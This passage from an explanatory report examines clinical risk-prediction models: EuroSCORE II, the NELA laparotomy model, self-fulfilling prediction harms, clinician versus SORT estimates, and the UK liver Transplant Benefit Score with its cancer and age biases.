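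Every model got worse within 27 months. XGBoost had the best combined score throughout but also the largest fall. The neural network's C-statistic dropped fastest, by nearly 0.04 over the period on the fitted trend, compared with about 0.01 for the random forest. Logistic regression was the only model whose calibration showed no clear decline. Some of the sharpest drops coincided with changes in the patients, such as in the share who needed urgent surgery. Dong and colleagues conclude that models may need updating but say nobody has settled how large a decline should trigger an update.

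The combined score for EuroSCORE II is hard to believe because it includes an expected calibration error of 36 percentage points. The average EuroSCORE II estimate was about 3%, and about 3% of patients died, so the error couldn't be much more than 6 points even if every estimate were as wrong as possible. The team probably calculated calibration with the score on the wrong scale, which would also make its Brier score and net benefit unreliable.

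The C-statistic is the fairer comparison because rescaling the predicted risks doesn't change it. On that measure, the best machine-learning models beat EuroSCORE II by about 0.035. A new logistic regression on the same risk factors closes more than half of that gap, so much of the advantage comes from fitting a model to recent UK patients, whichever algorithm is used.

### Deep learning against the cardiac scores

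Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, might do better with larger data sets or with raw signals such as heart tracings. Shuaibu, Al Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Predictive Accuracy of Deep Learning Algorithms for Postoperative Mortality*, pooled six studies that compared deep learning with an established score or a logistic regression on the same patients. Their review has not yet been peer-reviewed. The pooled C-statistic was 0.856 for deep learning (95% interval 0.774 to 0.913) and 0.815 for the older methods (0.754 to 0.864).

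Shuaibu and colleagues conclude that deep learning is statistically superior, but the intervals overlap heavily and the studies disagree. In one study, a network that read heart tracings scored 0.829, lower than the established American score's 0.884. The best result, 0.968, came from a study of only 325 patients, which the reviewers rated at high risk of bias because such a small sample makes overfitting more likely.

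They rated most of the other studies at low risk of bias, crediting large registries with data from many hospitals. This seems inconsistent with their conclusion, which criticises too much reliance on old records from single centres. About 90% of the patients come from one study, in which a neural network scored 0.880 and logistic regression 0.820. That study has 227,087 patients, exactly the number in Dong and colleagues' study, where the neural network scored 0.813, slightly below logistic regression. If both used the same audit data, one of the results needs explaining.

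The bigger gap is that the studies almost never reported calibration. Shuaibu and colleagues call this the most significant barrier to using the models in practice. In their example, a model ranks patients correctly but assigns an 18% risk of death to someone whose true risk is 6%. A surgeon might refuse to operate on that patient. The original EuroSCORE made this kind of error for years, and surgeons found out because hospitals compared their death counts with its predictions.

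### Who counts the deaths

Professional societies and national audits do most of this checking, because they have the outcome data. The UK audit that Dong and colleagues used covers every National Health Service hospital that performs heart surgery, and some private ones. *Rethinking Preoperative Risk Evaluation* notes that Austria has made EuroSCORE II a compulsory quality measure in its national registry.

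In the United States, the Society of Thoracic Surgeons (STS) runs a national database and the risk models built on it. The STS score has separate models for different operations, whereas EuroSCORE II has one for all. Saito and colleagues report that the two scores rank patients by risk about equally well, and that the STS recalibrates its score continuously and updates it periodically. EuroSCORE has been fully replaced only once since 1999. The STS can also add models as its records accumulate. In April 2025 it launched a calculator for surgery on the aorta near the heart, based on more than 67,000 operations from July 2017 to December 2024 (Society of Thoracic Surgeons, 2025).

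These bodies are independent of any one surgeon but not of the surgical profession. Hospitals volunteered to supply the EuroSCORE II data, and each appointed someone to confirm that its own records were complete and accurate. Nashef and colleagues ran automatic checks for errors but couldn't afford to send researchers to verify the records.

Surgeons also have a reason to accept a score that overpredicts deaths. Hospitals and auditors judge results by the ratio of observed to predicted deaths, and a ratio below 1 looks better than expected. Suppose a surgeon in 2010 had a mix of patients typical of the EuroSCORE II data, and 6% of them died, about 50% more than the 3.9% average. The original logistic score would have predicted 7.57%, giving a ratio of 0.79, so the surgeon would have appeared to beat the standard by about a fifth. Refitting the score would remove that apparent advantage.

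Hospitals can get the same effect by exaggerating how sick their patients are or how much surgery they had. Under EuroSCORE II, recording a single valve operation as two major procedures raises the predicted odds of death by 73%. Nashef acknowledged at the launch that all models can be gamed this way, and said he hoped no surgeon would do it.

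## Emergency laparotomy: when a low estimate decides who is operated on

An emergency laparotomy is an urgent operation in which surgeons open the abdomen, usually because the bowel has burst, become blocked or lost its blood supply. About 32,000 people a year have one in England and Wales. *Tenth Patient Report of the National Emergency Laparotomy Audit* (Al-Eryani, Saunders and Taylor, 2025) reports that 8.1% of those operated on in the year to April 2024 died within 30 days. Surgeons decide not to operate on some patients because they expect them to die even with surgery. The National Emergency Laparotomy Audit (NELA) has a risk model that, like EuroSCORE, is based only on patients who had surgery. Since 2024, the audit has also collected records of patients who needed the operation but did not have it.

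### A model built to compare hospitals

*Development and internal validation of a novel risk adjustment model* (2018) describes the first NELA model, a logistic regression that estimates the risk of death within 30 days of surgery. The researchers fitted it to 38,830 patients, of whom 4,458 (11.5%) died. The inputs include age, blood pressure, heart rate, cancer and the ASA grade, which is an anaesthetist's rating of the patient's general health. Estimates ranged from 1% to 50%. The C-statistic was 0.863, or 0.861 after bootstrap correction. The researchers described the calibration as excellent, but this was an internal test.

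The model was designed to make comparisons between hospitals fair. The review *Perioperative risk scores* notes that clinicians increasingly use it to estimate the risk for individual patients. This is harder, because errors that cancel out across a hospital's patients can still make an individual patient's estimate wrong.

NELA has revised the model twice. In October 2020 it kept the same inputs but recalculated their weights from more recent patients, because national mortality had fallen and hospitals were supplying better data. It did not know whether other calculator apps had adopted the new weights, so two doctors using different apps could have got different estimates for the same patient. In 2023 NELA cut the number of inputs from 22 to 13.

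Danish researchers tested the 13-input version on 679 patients from one Copenhagen hospital, 90 of whom (13.3%) died within 30 days. *External Validation of the NELA Prognostic Model in Emergency Abdominal Surgery* (2025) gives an AUROC of 0.87, about the same as for the longer version. Estimated and observed risk differed by an average of 4.2 percentage points, which is a lot compared with a death rate of 13.3%. An earlier study of 650 patients, cited in *Comparison between P-POSSUM and NELA risk score for patients undergoing emergency laparotomy*, found that the NELA score underestimated risk, while P-POSSUM, an older surgical score, overestimated it.

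### What a risk of 5% triggers

NELA classes patients as high-risk if their estimated risk of death is 5% or more, if they are frail, if clinicians judge them high-risk for another reason, or if nobody has formally assessed their risk. It expects high-risk patients to have a consultant surgeon and a consultant anaesthetist in theatre and to go straight to critical care afterwards. Because unassessed patients count as high-risk, a hospital cannot avoid these standards by skipping the calculation. In 2023–24, 52.9% of patients were high-risk. Al-Eryani and colleagues report that a consultant surgeon was present for 96.4% of these patients and a consultant anaesthetist for 92.3%, and that 77.6% went directly to critical care.

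Used this way, an accurate estimate of risk can prompt better care and then appear too high. If a patient's risk of death is 20% with ordinary care and 15% with a consultant team and a critical care bed, a model that assumed ordinary care will seem to have overestimated the risk when the patient gets the extra care. When a low survival estimate leads surgeons not to operate, the patient's death can make the estimate look correct, so errors are much harder to notice.

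### How the audit checks its estimates against deaths

NELA can link patients' records to death registrations, so it can count people who die at home after discharge. The *2026 Patient Report of the National Emergency Laparotomy Audit* (Loh, Price and colleagues, 2026) used data from the Office for National Statistics for patients treated in England and Wales, and from a separate service for Northern Ireland.

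Each hospital also receives a regular comparison of its deaths with the model's estimates. NELA's *Monthly Report* calculates a hospital's risk-adjusted mortality by multiplying its ratio of observed to expected deaths by the national death rate. If the ratio is 1.25 and the national rate is 8.1%, the hospital's risk-adjusted mortality is 10.1%.

A high ratio of actual to predicted deaths could mean poor care or a model that underestimates risk. NELA can often tell which, because it has data from nearly every hospital. If only one hospital has a high ratio, the likely cause is something at that hospital, whereas high ratios across the country suggest the model is out of date. In 2023–24, seven of 167 hospitals had mortality above the upper 95% limit, when about four would be expected by chance. Two of the seven were far enough above it, or had been above it often enough, to need a formal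 review. Both hospitals reviewed their own cases, and NELA confirmed them as outliers.

The audit is incomplete because hospitals submitted only 72.5% of eligible operations, and it can't show whether the missing patients fared better or worse than those included. NELA's *Patient Information* describes clinical audits as the work of independent organisations. NELA is independent of the hospitals but not of the model, because it maintains the model and decides when to update it.

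### The patients nobody operated on

NELA fits its model to patients who had surgery. Two patients can have the same values for all 13 inputs even though a surgeon at the bedside can see that one is much weaker. If surgeons usually decide not to operate on the weaker patients, the model's data will contain mostly stronger ones, and its estimates will be too optimistic for the weaker ones. Statistical corrections for this kind of selection exist, and UK liver allocation relies on them, but they also need records of untreated patients.

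Until recently, records of patients who did not have the operation were scarce. *Enhanced Recovery After Surgery (ERAS®) Society Consensus Guidelines for Emergency Laparotomy* describes a hospital where 100 patients, 32% of those admitted with an acute abdominal problem, did not have it, and 63 of them died within 30 days. At a Danish hospital, only 8.3% of eligible patients went without surgery. *Operative and non-operative management for intestinal emergencies* (Darbyshire, Kostakis and colleagues, 2023) reports a figure of 43.7% in Portsmouth, but the study identified patients by diagnosis codes, which probably included people who never needed an operation. The difference between hospitals must come partly from how eligible patients were defined and partly from surgeons' willingness to operate.

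NELA's first national collection covers 943 patients at 91 hospitals, admitted between April 2024 and March 2025. All had a suspected perforation (a hole in the bowel) or ischaemia (loss of its blood supply) that would normally call for emergency surgery. Loh and colleagues could follow 919 of them from the date of the decision not to operate:

| Condition | Alive at 30 days | Alive at 90 days |
|---|---|---|
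| Perforation | 22.8% | 16.0% |
| Ischaemia | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Both | 10.7% | 5.4% |
| All patients | 19.8% | 13.3% |

A surgeon who quoted "0 to 10%" for survival without an operation would have been too pessimistic about survival at 30 days, especially for patients with a perforation. The range would have been right for patients with ischaemia at 90 days.

The median NELA estimate for these 943 patients was a 41% risk of death with surgery, or 59% survival. That estimate is based on patients whom surgeons had accepted, so it can't be compared directly with the 19.8% survival rate without surgery. Documented reasons for not operating included having several serious illnesses (67.1% of cases), frailty (57.3%), being too unwell for surgery (31.4%) and advanced cancer (19.0%), and the score's 13 inputs can capture these only in part. In 10.2% of cases the patient had declined surgery. The patients'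 survival rate with surgery would probably have been below 59%, but nobody knows by how much.

A high NELA risk score was a documented reason for not operating in 52.0% of cases. The score therefore helps decide which patients have the operation, and its accuracy can later be checked only in those patients. Before the decision, 27.7% of patients had no formal risk assessment. The Royal College of Anaesthetists' *First National NoLap Report launched today* (2026) adds that in one in five decisions, neither the patient nor the next of kin took part.

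Only about half the hospitals that report operations to NELA contributed to the collection. Hospitals have trouble finding patients who were not operated on, because there is no equivalent of theatre records for decisions not to operate. They are most likely to miss patients who never saw a surgeon. The college expects to publish a second year of data in 2027.

### What happened when surgeons operated against the odds

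Surgeons do sometimes operate on patients with very poor estimates. *Beyond high-risk* (2023) examined 161,337 patients in the NELA database and found 5,193 with an estimated risk of death of at least 50%. The first column here converts the risk bands to survival:

| Estimated survival at 30 days | Patients | Alive at 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 41–50% | 2,437 | 43% |
| 31–40% | 1,484 | 34% |
| 21–30% | 840 | 27% |
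| 20% or less | 423 | 17% |

Everyone alive at 90 days was also alive at 30 days, so survival at 30 days was at least as high as the last column. The estimates were therefore not too optimistic for these patients, and perhaps slightly too pessimistic. If hospitals had refused surgery to everyone with an estimated risk of 50% or more, about 1,850 people who lived for at least 90 days would not have had their operation. A few of them might have survived without it.

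No cut-off on a risk score cleanly separates patients for whom surgery is futile from the rest. *Quantitative futility in emergency laparotomy* examined 7,442 patients who died within three days of surgery, about 4% of the audit's records. Their median P-POSSUM estimate was a 49.3% risk of death, so half of the patients whose operations proved futile by this measure had an estimated chance of survival above 50%.

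These patients had surgery because someone thought it worth trying, so they were probably stronger than others with the same score. Their results can't show what would have happened to the 943.

### How a wrong estimate can look right

Suppose 100 patients each have a 20% chance of survival with surgery and no chance without it. The model wrongly estimates their chance with surgery at 5%. Surgeons accept the estimate for 90 of them, who die without the operation. They operate on the other ten, and two survive.

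A hospital that counts all 100 patients finds that 2% survived. The model predicted 5%, so its estimate looks accurate or even slightly optimistic. If surgeons had operated on everyone, about 20 patients would have lived. The wrong estimate therefore caused about 18 deaths, which are also the main evidence that it was accurate.

An estimate of survival *with surgery* should be tested only against the patients who had surgery, not against the whole group, most of whom did not. Ten patients had the operation and two survived (20%), but ten is too few to settle the question. If the true chance of survival were 5%, two or more of ten would still survive about 9% of the time, so a reviewer could reasonably attribute the result to luck. With four or more survivors from 20 operations, the corresponding probability would be 1.6%, which would be good evidence that the estimate was too low. But the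 more surgeons trust a low estimate, the fewer operations there are to test it, and if they trust it completely, there are none.

Retraining can make the error worse. If developers refit the model to all 100 patients without recording who had surgery, its estimate for the next such patient will be 2%, and surgeons will operate even less often. NELA avoids this because it fits its model only to patients who had operations, but it still has very few patients from which to correct an estimate that is too low.

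### When an accurate model causes harm

The model in that example was wrong from the start. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that an initially accurate model can also do harm, and that it will then score better on a common check than it did before.

They consider patients who differ in one yes-or-no characteristic X, such as frailty. Before the model arrives, doctors treat everyone or no one. Afterwards they treat only the patients whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold. Let Y = 1 mean survival, π₀ the old treatment policy and π_f the policy based on the model. The model is self-fulfilling if its ranking of patients is at least as good after the change:

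AUROC(π_f) ≥ AUROC(π₀)

It is harmful if some group x survives less often than before:

P(Y = 1 | X = x, under π_f) < P(Y = 1 | X = x, under π₀)

Both conditions hold if doctors used to treat everyone, now treat only the patients with the better outlook, and the treatment helps both groups. An invented case with 100 fitter and 100 frailer patients shows why. With surgery, 80% of the fitter group and 40% of the frailer group survive, and the model predicts both rates exactly. Without surgery, 5% of the frailer group survive. The hospital then stops operating on anyone with an estimate below 50%.

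| Policy | Fitter survivors | Frailer survivors | Total | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operate on everyone | 80 | 40 | 120 | 0.71 |
| Operate only above 50% | 80 | 5 | 85 | 0.88 |

Thirty-five more people die, and the AUROC rises because the two groups' outcomes are now further apart. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also ran simulations in which harmful policies raised the AUROC by more than 0.1 without extreme treatment effects. The AUROC can also fall when doctors give effective extra care to high-risk patients who previously went without it, because more of those patients survive. A hospital that judged the model by its AUROC might then withdraw it even though it was saving lives.

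Calibration is more informative here, up to a point. In the example, the model predicts 80 deaths among the 200 patients, but 115 occur. A second theorem shows that a model calibrated before its introduction stays calibrated afterwards only if, for every group,

π₀(x) = π_f(x), or the treatment makes no difference to that group's outcome.

Good calibration before and after deployment therefore means that using the model did not change survival. Poor calibration afterwards shows that survival changed, but it could be for better or worse. A hospital that responded by recalibrating would lower the frailer group's estimate from 40% to 5%. The model would then fit the outcomes perfectly, and surgeons would have even more reason not to operate.

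The theorem also assumes that someone counts every patient. An audit of operations alone would cover only the fitter group, in which 80% were predicted to survive and 80% did, so it would show no error. NELA therefore has good reason to follow patients who have no surgery.

The proofs do not transfer directly to emergency laparotomy, because surgeons there never operated on everyone, and real patients differ in far more than one characteristic. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave those cases to future work. The cluster randomised trial they recommend would still apply. It would give the model to a random selection of clinicians and compare the outcomes of all patients. A before-and-after comparison would be unreliable because deaths within 30 days of emergency laparotomy fell from 11.7% to 8.1% over ten years of the audit, so a model introduced during that time could have looked helpful whatever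 its actual effect.

### Clinicians' estimates against scores

Surgeons were turning patients down long before they had risk scores, so a score's errors matter most if clinicians would predict better without it. The largest direct comparison is *Developing and validating subjective and objective risk-assessment measures for predicting mortality* (Wong, Harris and colleagues, 2020). For one week in 2017, 274 hospitals in the UK, Australia and New Zealand recorded nearly all adults having non-obstetric inpatient surgery. Before each operation, the team chose one of six bands for the patient's risk of death within 30 days, from under 1% to over 50%. Of 22,631 patients, 317 (1.4%) died in hospital within 30 days.

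The researchers compared these judgements with the Surgical Outcome Risk Tool (SORT), a short published score, in the 17,845 patients whose teams had not used a risk calculator:

| Method | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.886 | 0.858–0.914 |
| SORT | 0.900 | 0.877–0.923 |
| Both combined | 0.920 | 0.899–0.940 |

The difference between clinicians and SORT could easily be due to chance. Both overestimated the risk of death. Part of the clinicians' overestimate may come from the method, which counted every answer of "under 1%" as 0.5%, although many of those patients must have had a much lower risk.

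The combined model is a logistic regression:

logit(risk of death) = −6.403 + 0.0403 × (SORT estimate in %) + c

Here c depends on the clinicians' band. It is 0 for under 1%, 3.074 for 5.1–10%, 4.156 for 10.1–50% and 5.028 for over 50%. For a patient with a SORT estimate of 10%, the combined risk is 0.2% if the clinicians chose the lowest band, 5.1% if they chose 5.1–10%, and 27% if they chose the highest. Their opinion changes the result a great deal, presumably because they can see things that SORT leaves out, such as frailty or a technically difficult operation. But the formula also corrects their pessimism. Even if they thought this patient more likely to die than not, the combined estimate would give a 73% chance of survival.

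Most of the improvement over clinicians alone came from correctly moving patients to a lower risk. Wong and colleagues tested the combination only by resampling the same patients, so it may do less well elsewhere. SORT's own errors do vary from place to place. *External validation of the Surgical Outcome Risk Tool (SORT)* covers 3,305 abdominal operations in the UK's independent sector. SORT predicted 25 deaths and 29 patients died, and it underestimated the risk of the highest-risk group. Wong and colleagues also used a formula to combine SORT with clinicians' estimates, which is different from showing clinicians a score and letting them revise their opinion.

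Every patient in the study had surgery, so it can't show whether clinicians are right about the people they turn down. The death rate was 1.4%, which means the study contains few patients as ill as those in NELA. Judgement and score are also less separate than the comparison suggests, because the ASA grade in NELA's model is a clinician's opinion. Al-Eryani and colleagues warn that a wrongly recorded grade can make the estimated risk too high or too low.

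In its 2018–19 data, NELA (2020) combined the two more crudely, taking the predicted risk to be the higher of the model's estimate and the clinicians'. That is a sensible precaution when deciding who needs a critical care bed, because overestimating the risk only means giving a bed to someone who could have done without it. It would be a poor way to decide who gets an operation. The higher of two imperfect estimates is too high on average even if each is right on average, so the rule would systematically understate patients' chances of surviving surgery.

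## UK liver allocation: survival with and without a transplant

Since March 2018, the United Kingdom has decided who gets the first offer of a donor liver by predicting each patient's survival with and without the transplant. The difference between the two predictions is the Transplant Benefit Score. This score is closer to the fictional DARIUS than EuroSCORE or the NELA model are, because those estimate survival only for patients who have the operation. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, built the score, calculates it and monitors its effects.

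### From two survival curves to one score

Before 2018, livers went to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose among its own patients by need. A working group started looking for a better system in November 2013. It was asked to find the one with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joins the list, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's current allocation policy, *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025). A year later the group recommended ranking patients by transplant benefit.

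NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a methods paper from November 2021, defines the score as

TBS = M2 − M1

where M2 is the patient's predicted survival over five years after receiving a particular liver, and M1 is the predicted survival over five years on the list. Each is an estimate under an action, in the sense defined earlier, but the unit is days of life and not a percentage. Each model produces a survival curve, S(t), and the prediction is the area under that curve, which is roughly the sum of the survival estimates for each day:

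expected days alive = S(1) + S(2) + … + S(1,826)

The algorithm's score depends on when within five years a patient is likely to die, as well as on the chance of surviving all five. A patient who is certain to live five years gets 1,826 days. A patient with an even chance of dying at once or living the full five years gets 913, and so does one who is certain to die after two and a half years. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues are therefore not quite right when they describe the algorithm, in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, as predicting each patient's likelihood of surviving five years.

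When a liver becomes available, a computer ranks the patients whose blood group and weight are compatible, and staff offer it to the patient at the top. That patient's centre has 45 minutes to answer and can accept the liver only for that patient. A surgeon can refuse a liver but can't move a patient up the list, and Narayanan and colleagues report that there is no appeal. Refusals are common. In the scheme's first 90 months, excluding the first wave of COVID-19, 4,419 livers reached the stage where the score ranks patients, and surgeons transplanted 2,389 of them into patients named at that stage, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*.

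The score covers only part of liver transplantation. Super-urgent patients come first, and most children have separate rules. One in ten of the remaining livers, chosen at random, goes to patients with "variant syndromes", who need a transplant for reasons that the usual measures of liver failure don't capture. The score is also used only for livers from donors who died by brain-stem criteria. Livers from donors whose hearts had stopped still go to the local centre, which can give them to anyone on its list. These livers carry about twice the risk of graft failure, but doctors can use them to help patients who rank low on the score.

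### The data behind M1 and M2

| Model | Data | Original version, 2006–2012 | Updated version, 2006–2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1, survival on the list | Registrations | 4,827 | 8,393 |
| M2, survival after transplant | Transplants | 3,484 | 6,261 |

Both are Cox models, and each has one version for patients with liver cancer and another for patients without it. Together they use seven facts about the donor and 21 about the recipient, including the recipient's age, kidney function, blood sodium and bilirubin (a pigment that builds up when the liver fails). For cancer patients, the models also use the number and size of the tumours and the level of a tumour marker.

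In M1, survival ends when a patient dies or is removed from the list because they have deteriorated. This is reasonable, because few people removed for that reason can expect to live long, but it makes M1 slightly different from a prediction of death.

Until September 2007 the registration form did not record whether a patient needed kidney support or was in hospital, so both answers were missing for about a fifth of patients. The statisticians filled the gaps by multiple imputation, which generates several plausible values for each missing answer. Normally they would then fit the model once for each set of values, so that the final uncertainty reflects the guesswork. Because 21 fits of M1 would have taken too much computing, they instead used the most frequent of 21 guesses for each patient and fitted the model once. This treats guesses as facts and favours the more common answer. The registry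 also contains plain errors, such as a lowest recorded body mass index of 3.1, which would mean that an adult 1.7 metres tall weighed 9 kg.

### Patients who leave the list for a transplant

M1 predicts how long people would live without a transplant, using data from a waiting list on which most people get one. Of the people registered each year since the scheme began, between 59% and 74% had a transplant within a year.

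M1 censors patients when they receive a transplant, because their survival without one can no longer be observed. An ordinary Cox model assumes that censored patients would have died at the same rate as similar patients who stayed on the list. NHS Blood and Transplant considered this assumption unsafe, because hospitals generally gave livers to the patients in greatest need. Many of the sickest patients left the list shortly before they would have died, so survival among those who remained made waiting look safer than it was.

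In an invented example, 100 people join the list, 40 with severe disease and 60 with mild disease. Without a transplant, 60% of the severe group and 10% of the mild group would die within a year, a total of 30 deaths and a one-year survival rate of 70%. Soon after registration, surgeons give transplants to 30 people in the severe group and 10 in the mild group.

| | Severe | Mild | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
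| Joined the list | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Had an early transplant | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Still waiting | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Died within a year while waiting | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Weight for each person still waiting | 4 | 1.2 | – |
| Weighted deaths | 24 | 6 | 30 |

Of the 60 people still waiting, 49 survive. A researcher who simply dropped the transplanted patients would put survival without a transplant at 82%, which is 12 points too high. Inverse probability of censoring weights correct this by letting each remaining patient stand in for similar patients who left:

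weight = 1 / P(no transplant by time t | patient's recorded details)

A quarter of the severe group stayed, so each person who stayed counts four times. Five-sixths of the mild group stayed, so each of those people counts 1.2 times. The weighted group again has 100 people and 30 deaths, so the survival estimate returns to 70%.

Transplants happen throughout the waiting period, so the weights change with time. The statisticians estimated them with a second survival model, in which the event was a transplant, and applied them in M1 at each death or removal.

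### What the weights need in order to work

The weights fail if the records omit a factor that influenced both treatment and outcome, as does any correction based on ordinary records. Suppose surgeons in the example could see which severe patients were frailest and transplanted those, leaving ten whose risk of death was 40%. Four of the ten die, and weighting counts them as 16 deaths. The survival estimate is then 78%, above the true 70%, and nobody could detect the error from the data.

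The weighting also requires that some patients of every kind go without a transplant. If surgeons had transplanted 39 of the 40 severe patients, the last one would have a weight of 40, and the survival estimate for the whole group would be 94% if that patient lived and 54% if they died. If surgeons had transplanted all 40, there would be no severe patient left to weight. The model of who gets a transplant must be accurate too, because its errors cause errors in the weights.

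M1 describes survival over five years with no transplant at all, so the score compares a transplant now with no transplant ever. Because a patient who misses one liver may well get another a month later, this comparison exaggerates what any particular liver adds, especially for patients who can safely wait. M2 also needs qualifying, because it is based only on patients whom surgeons chose to transplant.

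The weights in M1 may have done little about the bias they were meant to remove, while making the model's confidence intervals wide. They came from a model of who got a transplant, which had exactly the same inputs as M1, apparently all recorded at registration. If those inputs explain who got a liver, an ordinary Cox model that contains them needs no weights, provided its form is right. If surgeons also responded to patients getting worse on the list, weights built from the same inputs can't correct for that. The example above needed weights because it averaged the severe and mild groups together, whereas M1 already adjusts for severity. Weights that used each patient's later blood results would have had a better chance of removing the bias.

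### The 2021 update and its simulated curve

By November 2019 the committee that monitors the scheme had raised concerns that some groups, especially cancer patients, were getting few liver offers. NHS Blood and Transplant's Liver Advisory Group set up a working unit of doctors and statisticians to see whether newer data would help.

The unit soon found that M1, which included year of registration as a factor, produced very different curves depending on the baseline year. The original version had assigned all new patients to the earliest year, so someone who joined the list in 2018 was given the outlook of a patient who joined in 2006, or 2009 if they had cancer. The unit decided to assign new patients to the most recent group of years instead.

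It then ran 14 simulations, which replayed the waiting list for the year from April 2018 under different versions of the models. The first ten varied the years of data and the baseline year. The last four were meant to address a shortage of data, because M1 has to predict survival over five years but few patients are still waiting after two. The unit looked at other registries and "known data", drew up a survival curve that its members considered clinically realistic, and adopted it as the baseline for M1.

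The shape of M1's curve over the last three of its five years therefore depends heavily on expert judgement. This was probably better than relying on a handful of long-waiting patients, who must have been unusual to wait so long. However, the judgement was needed because the registry had too little data, so nobody can test it against the same registry. The unit also kept only statistically significant factors, which it chose using models fitted without the censoring weights. It recommended using the estimates for those factors, so the update seems to have dropped the weights altogether.

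The simulations compared versions by the number of deaths and removals, the share of livers for which a cancer patient ranked first, and the total years of life. When a patient's simulated treatment differed from their real one, the simulations had to use expected survival. If those estimates come from M1 and M2, a rule that maximises M2 − M1 has a built-in advantage in the comparison.

### Deaths on the waiting list

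*Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by Allen, Taylor and colleagues, compared registry data from before the change with data from the first two years after it. Deaths on the waiting list fell (p < 0.0001) and survival from the date of listing improved (p = 0.005), while survival after transplant did not worsen. Several of the paper's authors had helped to design or run the scheme, but deaths are hard to misreport and the registry covers the whole country.

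Later figures are less impressive. NHS Blood and Transplant counted the patients who died or became too ill for a transplant:

| Time since joining the list | Before the scheme | Yearly groups since |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 10–11% | 6–12% |
| Two years | 12–14% | 9–14% |

The years since 2018 have ranged from clearly better than before to no better, and the pandemic disrupted some of them. Survival at 90 days and one year after transplant did not change significantly.

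It is also hard to tell how much of the early improvement came from the score, because the scheme began sharing livers nationally on the same day. National sharing would have helped very ill patients in regions with few donors under almost any sensible ranking. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that the gain came from national sharing or a better assessment of need, not from predicting survival after transplant. A trial could have separated the effects of sharing and the score by sharing livers nationally in every region but using the score in only some. Without such a trial, the results are better evidence for the scheme as a whole than for either model. A fall in deaths also does not show that M1 and M2 are calibrated, since an error of the same number of days in every patient's estimate would leave the ranking unchanged.

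### Why cancer raised predicted survival

During the first three years, patients with liver cancer rarely got a liver through the score. To find out why, Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) tested the algorithm on simulated patients in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*. Adding a cancer to patients with chronic liver disease, with everything else unchanged, raised their predicted survival without a transplant. The median ratio was 2.08 for a small tumour (1.38 to 5.05 for the middle half of patients), 1.49 for a large tumour and 2.07 for several tumours.

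A patient with an M1 of 400 days and an M2 of 1,600 days has a score of 1,200. If a small tumour multiplies M1 by 2.08, M1 rises to 832 days and the score falls to 768, even if the tumour doesn't change M2. The patient moves down the list despite being sicker.

Using separate models for cancer probably explains this. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the cancer patients in the data may have been healthier in other ways, and the registry figures in the methods paper support this. In the original data, the median bilirubin was 21 for cancer patients and 57 for the others, and 4% of cancer patients were in hospital at registration compared with 17% of the others. The cancer version of M1 came from 660 patients, most of whom had livers that still worked fairly well, so it was based on little information about people with both a tumour and a badly failing liver. Neither model looks strange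 by itself, so the problem appears only when someone runs the same patient through both.

Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues (2023) defended the score in a reply, *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm*. They work at transplant centres in Leeds and London, and one of them, Varuna Aluvihare, had sat on the working unit for the 2021 update. According to a reader's comment below the essay by Narayanan and colleagues, the reply argued that young patients with cancer have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer comes back, and that the score has reduced deaths on the waiting list.

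The first point is a fair reason for cancer patients to score lower on average. A version of the argument might also justify the result of the simulation, which kept the blood results the same and changed only the cancer. Someone with good blood results and no cancer usually joins the list because of another problem, perhaps repeated bleeding or infections, that the score may not record. Someone with the same blood results and a small tumour is on the list because of the tumour, and could well live longer without a transplant than the first person. M1's estimates might then be accurate for the patients on the list, even though adding a tumour to any one of them would shorten that person's life.

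Attia and colleagues found that cancer patients were 1.58 times as likely as other patients to leave the list through death or deterioration (95% interval 1.22 to 2.06). This suggests that M1 was too optimistic about them, but doesn't prove it. Cancer patients were also getting fewer livers, so more of them stayed on the list long enough to deteriorate, which would raise that figure even if M1 were accurate. A better test would compare M1's predictions with deaths and removals at each point in the wait, correcting for transplants. Still, a ratio of 2 for several tumours is hard to believe, and the 2022 version of the score was meant to correct the problem.

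### The five-year cap and younger patients

In 2015, before the scheme began, a patient group objected to its other main fault, which was counting only five years of survival. In feedback that Narayanan and colleagues quote, the group warned that this would underestimate the benefit to younger patients, who could expect to live much longer with a new liver.

Researchers later measured the effect using records of 2,093 people assessed at the Scottish transplant unit in Edinburgh, together with synthetic data. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient organisations, cites their 2024 study. Disease was equally severe in the older and younger patients, with a median of 56 in both groups on the UK's standard scale of liver failure, but the predictions were very different:

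| Median prediction | Aged 60 and over | Aged 25–49 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a transplant (M2) | 1,599 days | 1,573 days | 26 days |
| Without a transplant (M1) | 263 days | 861 days | −598 days |
| M2 − M1 | 1,336 days | 712 days | 624 days |

(The median scores were 1,317 and 706; the median of a difference is not exactly the difference between the medians.) The older patients' benefit is nearly twice as large, and 598 of the 624 days come from M1. M2 hardly matters because, with a transplant, both groups are likely to live for most of the five years, and the cap excludes any survival beyond that. The designers preferred this score to one based on need alone because it includes survival after transplant, but in practice it ranks patients mostly by need.

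Some older patients could score high enough to make a liver offer likely while their disease was still too mild to qualify for the waiting list. Many younger patients had to be ill enough to score above 60 on the severity scale before an offer became likely. The American and Eurotransplant systems, which rank patients by severity, favoured neither age group.

Removing the cap would probably reverse the order. If the risk of death without a transplant stayed constant beyond five years, the typical older patient could expect to live 263 days without one and the typical younger patient about 1,040. The younger patient would then gain more from a transplant if they could expect to live just over two years longer with the new liver than the older patient could. That would easily be true for most pairs of a 35-year-old and a 65-year-old.

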